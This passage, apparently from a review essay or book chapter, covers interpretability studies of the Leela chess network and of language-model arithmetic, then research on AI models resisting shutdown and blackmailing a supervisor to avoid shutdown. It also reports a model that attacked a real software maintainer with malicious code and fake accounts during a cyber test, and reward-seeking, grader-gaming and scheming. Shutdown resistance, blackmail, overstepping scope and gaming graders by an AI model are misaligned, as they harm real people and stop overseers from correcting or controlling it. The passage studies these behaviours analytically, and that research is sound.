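They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries it from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

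Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and did not claim that the network does so in every position. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes identified the seventh with low accuracy. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move. The network may therefore have several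 specialised ways of looking ahead rather than one general procedure.

### Reading a move from every layer

These studies showed that look-ahead contributes to the network's successes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked whether the network also looks ahead when it chooses the wrong move.

Their main tool was the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. Each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, adds something to the activations, and normally only the final result reaches the policy output. To read layer 8, for example, the researchers zeroed out the contributions of layers 9 to 14, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the policy output. This gives a probability for every legal move at that layer.

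Policies from later layers play much better. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,030 at layer 8, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The last gap of 598 points means the full network would be expected to score about 97 per cent against layer 13, so the final layer helps a great deal in ordinary play.

However, it does harm in some positions. Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 puzzles for difficult ones in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They kept only puzzles in which the network, once given the first move, played the rest of the winning line. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 difficult puzzles that the network solved. Four other Leela networks also lost solutions that their earlier layers had ranked first.

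### One position, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves. The queen captures a piece on f1 with check, White takes the queen, and Black's next move is mate. The probabilities of three of Black's moves change as follows:

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
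| 8 | 51.8% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

Layer 0 almost certainly has not looked ahead. It gives 98 per cent of the probability to four queen captures, one of which happens to win, so it seems to favour captures in general. The jump at layer 12 is better evidence of look-ahead, because that layer contains the attention head that carries information back from the third move. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the relevant connection in that head, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

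The last two layers then shift most of the probability to quieter moves, all of which lose. The retreat to c8 ranks first, followed by a queen move to d7 with 24.7 per cent.

### Is look-ahead still operating?

An early layer can favour the winning move because it is a capture, so a correct answer in the middle of the network does not prove that the network looked ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. They counted look-ahead as present if this patch lowered the log-odds of the winning move by a larger amount than 95 per cent of patches to random squares did, and 85.9 per cent of the puzzles suitable for this test met that criterion.

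It is harder to show that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the winning move. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13 still ranked the winning move first. They then cut the connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. The winning move no longer ranked first in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. Also cutting a second connection, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4 per cent.

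These are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. We can't tell from them how many of the 8,648 solutions depended on look-ahead and how many a heuristic would have found anyway. But they show that look-ahead helped find the winning move in a substantial share of the puzzles where the network failed to play it.

### The pull towards safe play

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind in material at some point in the winning line. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. The sacrifice figure is high partly because the researchers selected difficult puzzles, which contain many sacrifices. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, sacrifices occurred in 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 26 per cent of those solved.

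The network solved 88.6 per cent of the general set, which includes roughly 2,300 puzzles with a sacrifice, so it does not follow the rule "never sacrifice". It is better described as having a disposition against sacrifices, which look-ahead overcomes in some positions but not in others.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favours safe play. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, scores features of a position such as the safety of the king and the threats against each player. For each feature c, they calculated

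Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. If a move with probability 0.7 lowers king safety by 20 points and one with probability 0.3 raises it by 10, the average change is −11. Across ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

For each of these preferences, they then found the direction in the activations that most increased it and pushed the activations the opposite way. The most effective edit made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Applied at layer 13, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the edit. In the general set, the edited network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Edits along random directions had much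 less effect.

With the edit, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the edit must do more than stop the final layer from discarding a finished solution. It may simply make the network favour forcing moves such as captures and checks, which are often correct in puzzles. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each feature tracks such moves. Features that tracked them more closely tended to work better, but the threat features worked even better than this relationship predicted. The evidence for a disposition towards safe play is good, though the researchers have not identified the mechanism that produces it.

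### Does the network want to win?

The network's own value estimate seems to contradict its choice of move. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning is higher after the solution than after the move the network chooses. In the position with the queen sacrifice, the estimate is 99.8 per cent after the solution and 0.3 per cent after the chosen move.

However, the researchers obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again. Before the move, the value estimate does not indicate a win either. Its average over all the forgotten puzzles is 21.6 per cent for a win, 42.1 per cent for a draw and 36.3 per cent for a loss. The network therefore does not predict a win when choosing its move and then play a different one.

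The low estimate makes sense if it predicts how the game will go given the network's own style of play. The value of a position should then equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the network is to choose each move:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

In the forgotten puzzles, the solution has an average probability of 16.9 per cent, and the network estimates that it leads to a win about 75.7 per cent of the time. The solution therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points to the overall chance of winning. The other moves contribute about 10, for a total of 23.0 per cent, close to the network's direct estimate of 21.6 per cent.

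We could still say that the network wants to win and wrongly believes that the sacrifice will fail. The steering experiment does not rule this out, because the edit may have changed how dangerous the opponent's threats seemed to the network rather than how much it avoids danger. The edits to the maze network's cheese channels left the same ambiguity. But even if the chess network has this false belief, it often also calculates the winning line correctly. Knowing that it wants to win, we still could not predict whether the belief or the calculation will determine its move.

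The goal explanation works better for the complete engine. The search program makes moves on an internal board and compares evaluations of the resulting positions, which the network alone does not do. The engine plays the solution in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles after examining 8 positions, and in 99.1 per cent after examining 2,048. It finds the win despite the network's initial preference, as we would expect of a system with the goal of winning.

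### When caution is sensible

A player who cannot calculate reliably has good reason to distrust sacrifices. If the player overlooks one defence, the sacrificed piece is lost for nothing, whereas a miscalculated quiet move usually does little harm. The network's tendency to avoid sacrifices could therefore be a reasonable way to try to win when its look-ahead is unreliable.

The final layer's overall record supports this, since removing the layer would lose more solutions than it saved, even in puzzles that reward bold play. Layer 13 ranks the solution first in 43.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 76.7 per cent of those the full network solves. That gives it about 21,900 correct first moves across both sets, compared with 23,601 for the full network.

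But a policy can be sensible on average without adjusting to the risk in each position. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where little can go wrong. If the network adjusted its caution to the reliability of its calculation, we would expect it to play these short lines. Its failure to play them looks more like a general habit carried over from ordinary games.

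Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that Leela's training targets favoured the safer moves. They ran the search that produces those targets on each puzzle, and on average it devoted 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network towards that move.

### Arithmetic by heuristics

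Researchers have also had to separate heuristics from a general method in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models answer short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many units, called neurons, each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers more likely.

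One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. If another promotes answers ending in 8, the two together narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. Further neurons can promote 158 over the others, so no single neuron has to calculate the answer.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' performance, and Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of them to a recognisable pattern. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. When the models answered wrongly, the relevant neurons were present but gave the correct answer too little support.

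Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found a more general method in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

These neurons form groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths, including 2, 5 and 10. A group with a cycle of 10 cannot distinguish 14 from 24, and one with a cycle of 2 tracks only whether the sum is odd or even. Together, however, the groups identify the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism as one general circuit whose parallel parts are ambiguous on their own.

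A neuron can therefore look like a crude heuristic on its own and still be part of a general method for addition. This weakens the conclusion that the models have no algorithm, at least for addition. The newer result may not extend to subtraction, multiplication and division, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, because about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it.

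Feucht and colleagues also found correct results that never reached the output. They took activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly and patched them into ordinary addition problems. The model then produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. It seems to have added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it could compute 30 and still not convert it to June. Unlike in Leela, nothing suggests that a competing preference caused the error.

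## Language models that resist shutdown

Researchers could test explanations of Leela's play by editing its activations. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading commercial language models, because their developers keep the weights private. When some of these models resisted shutdown in experiments, researchers mostly tested competing explanations by changing the models' instructions. A tendency to finish whatever task the user has set explains most of the results at least as well as a drive for self-preservation does.

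### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, first reported the behaviour in 2025. Its researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems, and the model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut the computer down. A model that accepted the shutdown would run the command anyway and leave the series unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to further problems.

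In an early batch of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown 79 times, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never did. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

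The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, at first resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent only when the message added that this instruction took priority over all others.

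Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This happened even though OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the system prompt, which comes before the user's message and usually contains the developer's standing instructions. The 97 per cent figure presumably comes from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, since it is well above Grok 4's rate with the instruction in the user's message.

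A simple behavioural rule does not predict the resistance. A model that followed the rule "run the command to get the next problem" would have run the command and been shut down. When their usual way of continuing was about to fail, the models that resisted found another without anyone telling them how. They therefore had a goal in the behavioural sense, at least during the task. It is less clear whether that goal was to finish the problems or to keep running.

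### Four explanations

A model with a drive for self-preservation would prefer to keep running, whatever it was doing. It might have learned this preference because continuing to run helps with almost every task. We would expect it to resist shutdown even after finishing its work, and to resist more strongly if the shutdown were permanent.

Training also rewards models for completing tasks, so they may simply have a strong disposition to finish what they start. Such a model should comply with shutdown once the task is over, and its behaviour shouldn't depend on whether it will ever run again. But a strong enough disposition may override even a clear instruction to stop.

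Alternatively, the model may resist shutdown because it is unclear which instruction has priority. The user has asked it to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that makes this impossible. If this ambiguity is the only cause, stating which instruction has priority should remove the resistance.

Finally, the model may be acting out one of the many stories in its training text about machines that refuse to be switched off. It may also respond to the warning as if it were a trick in a puzzle. In either case, dramatic wording should produce more resistance than plain wording.

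| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task | Prompt gives shutdown priority | Shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Still resists | May still resist | Resists more |
| Finishing the task | Complies | Complies unless the disposition is very strong | No difference |
| Unclear priority | Complies | Complies | No difference |
| Acting out a story | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Resists more if the wording is dramatic |

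Palisade tried some of these variations in early experiments. When the researchers warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, every model they tested resisted more. This fits self-preservation, but it also fits the story explanation, because the warning sounds like science fiction. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models.

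### Stating the priority clearly

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar experiment to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. Trying to hand in its answers early, for example, counted as non-compliance. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

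| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it hands in its answers | 100% |

The last two rows are the best evidence against self-preservation. In the fourth, the team told Gemini they would wipe it as well as switch off the machine, and it still complied every time. In the fifth, they did not clarify the priority, but finishing the task first removed the conflict. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these three versions.

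A perfect record over 1,000 runs does not mean that resistance is impossible. If the true rate of non-compliance were p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that Gemini's rate was below 0.3 per cent with these particular prompts, but other wording could bring the resistance back. The team made no claim that their instructions would work in general.

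When Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, its written reasoning always included a need to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. So the explanation based on unclear priorities and the puzzle version of the story explanation may both be right. A weak preference for staying on could also exist, but this experiment would be unlikely to reveal it because clear instructions had such a large effect.

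### When clear instructions are not enough

In 2025, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of tests, although Palisade's clearer prompts told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the experiment and found that they worked less well than the team's.

One difference is that the DeepMind prompt told the model to keep running the command. Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the warning, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept the shutdown. But such confusion can't explain Palisade's figures, since a model that did nothing would not have counted as resisting.

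Unclear priorities also do not explain why models were less likely to follow the instruction to allow shutdown when it was moved to the system prompt. If they were unsure which instruction mattered more, putting this one in the more authoritative place should have made them more likely to follow it. Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of trials even after the researchers had told it which instruction took priority. For these models, a strong disposition to finish tasks seems a more plausible explanation than confusion alone.

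A reader of Palisade's first report tested this idea by describing the experiment to the models as a scoring scheme. A model would earn points for solving problems until it received a shutdown notice, and then only for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When the prompt also warned that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice and the others never did. The reader had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 provides the cleaner test. Redefining success removed almost all the resistance, as we would expect if the models wanted to complete the task or, on a separate hypothesis, to earn reward.

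Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results are much evidence of whether AI systems would resist shutdown when the consequences were catastrophic. The experiments used one kind of task, in which continuing would cause no serious harm. Once the models had clear instructions, resistance was largely confined to Grok 4, and the DeepMind results suggest that further clarification might have reduced it. These are good reasons not to generalise from the rates of resistance, but they do not show that the disposition to finish tasks is harmless, and the disagreement over the DeepMind results was mainly about whether it is.

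### Task-bound and general self-preservation

The DeepMind team concluded that the experiment offered little evidence of a survival drive. A critic objected that many people worried instead about instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system may resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish some maths problems is already reasoning this way. An explicit instruction may outweigh this reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with some task.

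A member of the team replied by distinguishing task-bound from general self-preservation. In the task-bound kind, a model resists shutdown only because it sees that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has given the model a preference for continuing to exist that persists across tasks. Task-bound self-preservation could entirely explain the experiments, so the team member thought they were no evidence for the general kind.

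The critic thought this distinction made little difference to the danger, because even a model that begins every conversation with a new goal and no interest in survival can work out each time that staying on would help it achieve that goal. The team member thought the distinction was crucial, because whoever sets a temporary goal can also set limits on it. A developer could tell the model never to do anything its creators would object to if they fully understood it, and to put this limit before any task.

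The shutdown experiments do not settle whether such a limit would work, because the successful prompts all mentioned shutdown specifically. Another reader asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would also have removed the resistance. The team member expected it would not, because the models were often unsure what the user intended in such a strange situation. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the results less reassuring, since developers would most need a general limit in situations they had not foreseen.

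To test for general self-preservation, an experimenter has to remove the task. Anthropic tried this in one version of a test in which a model reads a company's emails. In the original version, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the other version, the models had no assigned goal, and their replacement would serve the company in the same way. Most still resorted to blackmail.

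A tendency to finish tasks does not explain that result well, but the researchers could not tell how much of it came from a desire for self-preservation. In their reasoning, some models wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others expressed doubt about the claim that their replacement had the same priorities.

### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the story in the blackmail test also ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the models under strong pressure. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

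Attempts to teach apes language seemed to succeed at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she saw a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But they had not recorded how often she made meaningless combinations, so they couldn't tell whether "water bird" was a coincidence.

The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In one utterance of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange, with no recognisable grammar. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzees had learned to keep making signs for things they liked until someone gave them what they wanted.

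Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has similar faults. It often relies on striking anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence doesn't support. One study they cite, of models that cheated at chess, counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but the model could equally have been playing badly. They also recommend a principle of parsimony much like Morgan's canon.

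They attribute the shutdown results to the models wavering between contradictory instructions. They suggest testing this with a harmless equivalent, in which an experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, then informs it that another is better. If the model sometimes recommends the second dessert, nobody will call it a threat to humanity, although it is formally doing the same thing as a model that resists shutdown.

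Researchers studying shutdown have now answered some of these criticisms. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials, so its conclusions do not depend on anecdotes. The DeepMind team added the missing controls by removing the conflict between instructions and changing what was at stake. Their results support Summerfield and colleagues' explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Grok 4 resisted shutdown 67 per cent of the time after the user had said which instruction to follow, so wavering does not describe its behaviour well.

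Running the dessert comparison would help explain why a model resists shutdown, by showing whether shutdown has any special significance for the model. It is less useful for judging the danger, because a model that ignores an instruction to stop may do a great deal of damage, even if it does so for the same reason that it occasionally ignores an instruction about dessert, which causes little trouble.

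Summerfield and colleagues also compare language models to actors. An actor who convincingly plays a gangster is not necessarily violent offstage, and a model's behaviour in an invented story may likewise be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The comparison is less reassuring because models cannot always tell whether a situation is invented.

### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model took harmful steps against real people and described them as part of the exercise. AISI is the government body where Summerfield and colleagues worked. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July.

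Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

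Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas". The obvious explanation was that it wanted to complete the exercise and falsely believed the maintainer was a simulated character. This resembles the suggestion that the Pong agent wants to return the ball but is wrong about where the ball is, but here researchers could correct the supposed false belief by telling the model the truth.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real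 internet. Another program then simulated the results of whatever the model did next.

They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the rate of attack did not fall, and even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every replay.

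The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the prohibition clearly had a large effect. The instruction might also work better in the system prompt or the user's message, where people would usually put it.

### What the replays exclude

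The replays rule out the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about its target. They also show that its answers to questions about right and wrong don't predict its conduct. Five of the six other models in the main comparison, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

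A more complicated version of the false-belief explanation remains possible. Mythos 5 may have recognised that the maintainer was real when asked, yet treated the maintainer as simulated while working. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by asking about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, the model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had encountered justified the change.

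Its arguments for this answer were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, even though 2026 was the correct year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

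If the model had simply been bad at judging evidence, we would expect some of its errors to favour stopping the task. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. They suggest that training may have favoured this tendency because it helped models complete their work, but they lacked the information about training needed to check. Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of separate incidents involving Claude models, finding biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

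On this account, the goal partly produces the false belief, so the belief can't excuse the behaviour the way poor eyesight might excuse a missed ball. However, the evidence is indirect because it consists largely of what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The replays also began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so it may have been following a rule such as "carry on with the current plan" rather than pursuing the protected data by any available means. An experimenter could test this by repeating the replay with an easy, permitted route to the data. A model pursuing the data should take the new route, while a model only continuing its plan should go on with the attack.

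### Other models and other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the attack was an isolated case. They started each challenge after several failed attempts to solve it and checked whether the model would then attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

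GPT-5.5's perfect record is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not go through with an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The other models' reasoning more often described the attack as harmful or beyond the limits of the task. A model that stops only because of practical obstacles might attack more often if attacking were easier.

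The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might therefore attack real people less often than it attacked these simulated ones, although its instructions prohibited attacking either.

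## Whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward

The shutdown experiments did not show whether o3 was seeking to complete its task or to earn reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use reward to shape a model without making the model seek it, so o3's training on scores doesn't settle the question. Until recently, people debated this mostly with theoretical arguments, but in 2026 researchers tested it by changing what versions of o3 believed about the program that graded them.

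### Reward as reinforcement

Turner, who had helped propose shard theory, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not pursue reward. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

His argument starts from the claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Early in training, the computations that lead to the press are about rubbish, such as "if there is rubbish straight ahead, grab it". Training strengthens these computations, but it doesn't add a thought about reward unless the robot already had one that contributed to the action.

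The robot may later learn that the button changes it. By then its decisions depend on rubbish, and it may foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and eventually stop it from tidying. That gives it a reason to leave the button alone. Similarly, a person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and never try it. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replied that the conditions for these theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

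A process that selects for high reward may not produce agents that want reward, though many people find it obvious that it will. Turner pointed out that evolution didn't produce people who mainly want to spread their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

On this view, training is more likely to produce many dispositions, each tied to certain contexts, than a single desire for reward. Turner expected capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but not to be motivated mainly by it. He limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, the algorithm that trained many of the Pong players.

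### Why language models are a harder case

The argument's weakest premise, at least for language models, is that agents don't think about reward early in training. A maze-solving network starts with random weights, but a language model has already trained on a lot of text about graders, exams and software tests, so in its first reinforcement learning episode it can reason that a coding task's tests probably check only one case. If that reasoning leads to a high score, training reinforces it. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had missed this, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts.

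Critics also objected to the restriction to model-free methods. The Sokoban network learned to plan without being given a planning procedure, so model-free training might also produce a network that learns what earns reward and then pursues it. One critic thought the argument covered only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that reward is the target for both humans and language models. The claim about reward goes too far as a general claim, because it assumes the answer to a question that experiments need to settle.

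A model may hack its reward without seeking reward. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. A model could do this out of a narrow habit of making tests pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as "skip". Such a model may never consider how anyone will score its work.

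Højmark and colleagues' own examples are harder to explain in this way. In one, a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. They selected this transcript for its clarity, but two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts in their tests for reward-seeking.

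### The behavioural selection model

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to compare the motives that training might produce. They start with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence during training if it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being reinforced. Some patterns are motivations, such as reward-seeking, which favours whichever actions the network predicts will lead to reward.

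Several very different kinds of model can score well in the same training. A reward-seeker does so because high scores are its goal. A schemer does so because a model that scores badly may be retrained, which would stop it from pursuing some other goal later. A model that aims to do what its user intends may also score well, as may one that follows a mixture of heuristics without any overall aim.

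A small calculation shows when training can tell these patterns apart. Suppose each pattern controls some share of a model's behaviour, and each round of training updates the shares by

new share = old share × (reward this pattern earns / average reward of all patterns)

This leaves out most of the details of real training. In 90 per cent of the tasks, the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, and every pattern earns a reward of 1. In the other 10 per cent, the grader has a flaw, so only a shortcut that the user would reject earns 1. The reward-seeker and the schemer always take the shortcut, the heuristics take it by chance half the time, and the pattern that serves the user never takes it.

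| Pattern | Share at the start | Average reward | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 80% | 0.95 | 19% |
| Serving the user | 18% | 0.90 | 0.02% |
| Reward-seeking | 1.8% | 1.00 | 73% |
| Scheming | 0.2% | 1.00 | 8% |

Reward-seeking overtakes serving the user after 22 rounds and overtakes the heuristics after 74. But it stays exactly nine times as common as scheming, because the two always earn the same reward. If the grader had no flaws, all four patterns would earn 1 on every task, and their shares would stay at their starting values.

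The outcome also depends on how well the reward-seeker understands its grader. If it misjudged the grader in a tenth of tasks and earned nothing in them, its average reward would fall to 0.9, and it would have no advantage over the pattern that serves the user.

The starting shares may matter more in practice than they do here. In a simple policy gradient algorithm, a pattern that controls 18 per cent of the behaviour gets ten times as many chances to be reinforced as one that controls 1.8 per cent, so an early lead can grow even if both are equally successful. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this "rich-get-richer" effect. The effect gives developers a reason to care which motives a language model can act on before reinforcement learning begins.

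*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training may lead to radically different outcomes once people use the trained model. It also acknowledges an important gap: a capable model may reflect on its own motives and change them, and the selection model does little to predict where that would lead.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

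Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that serves its developers behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

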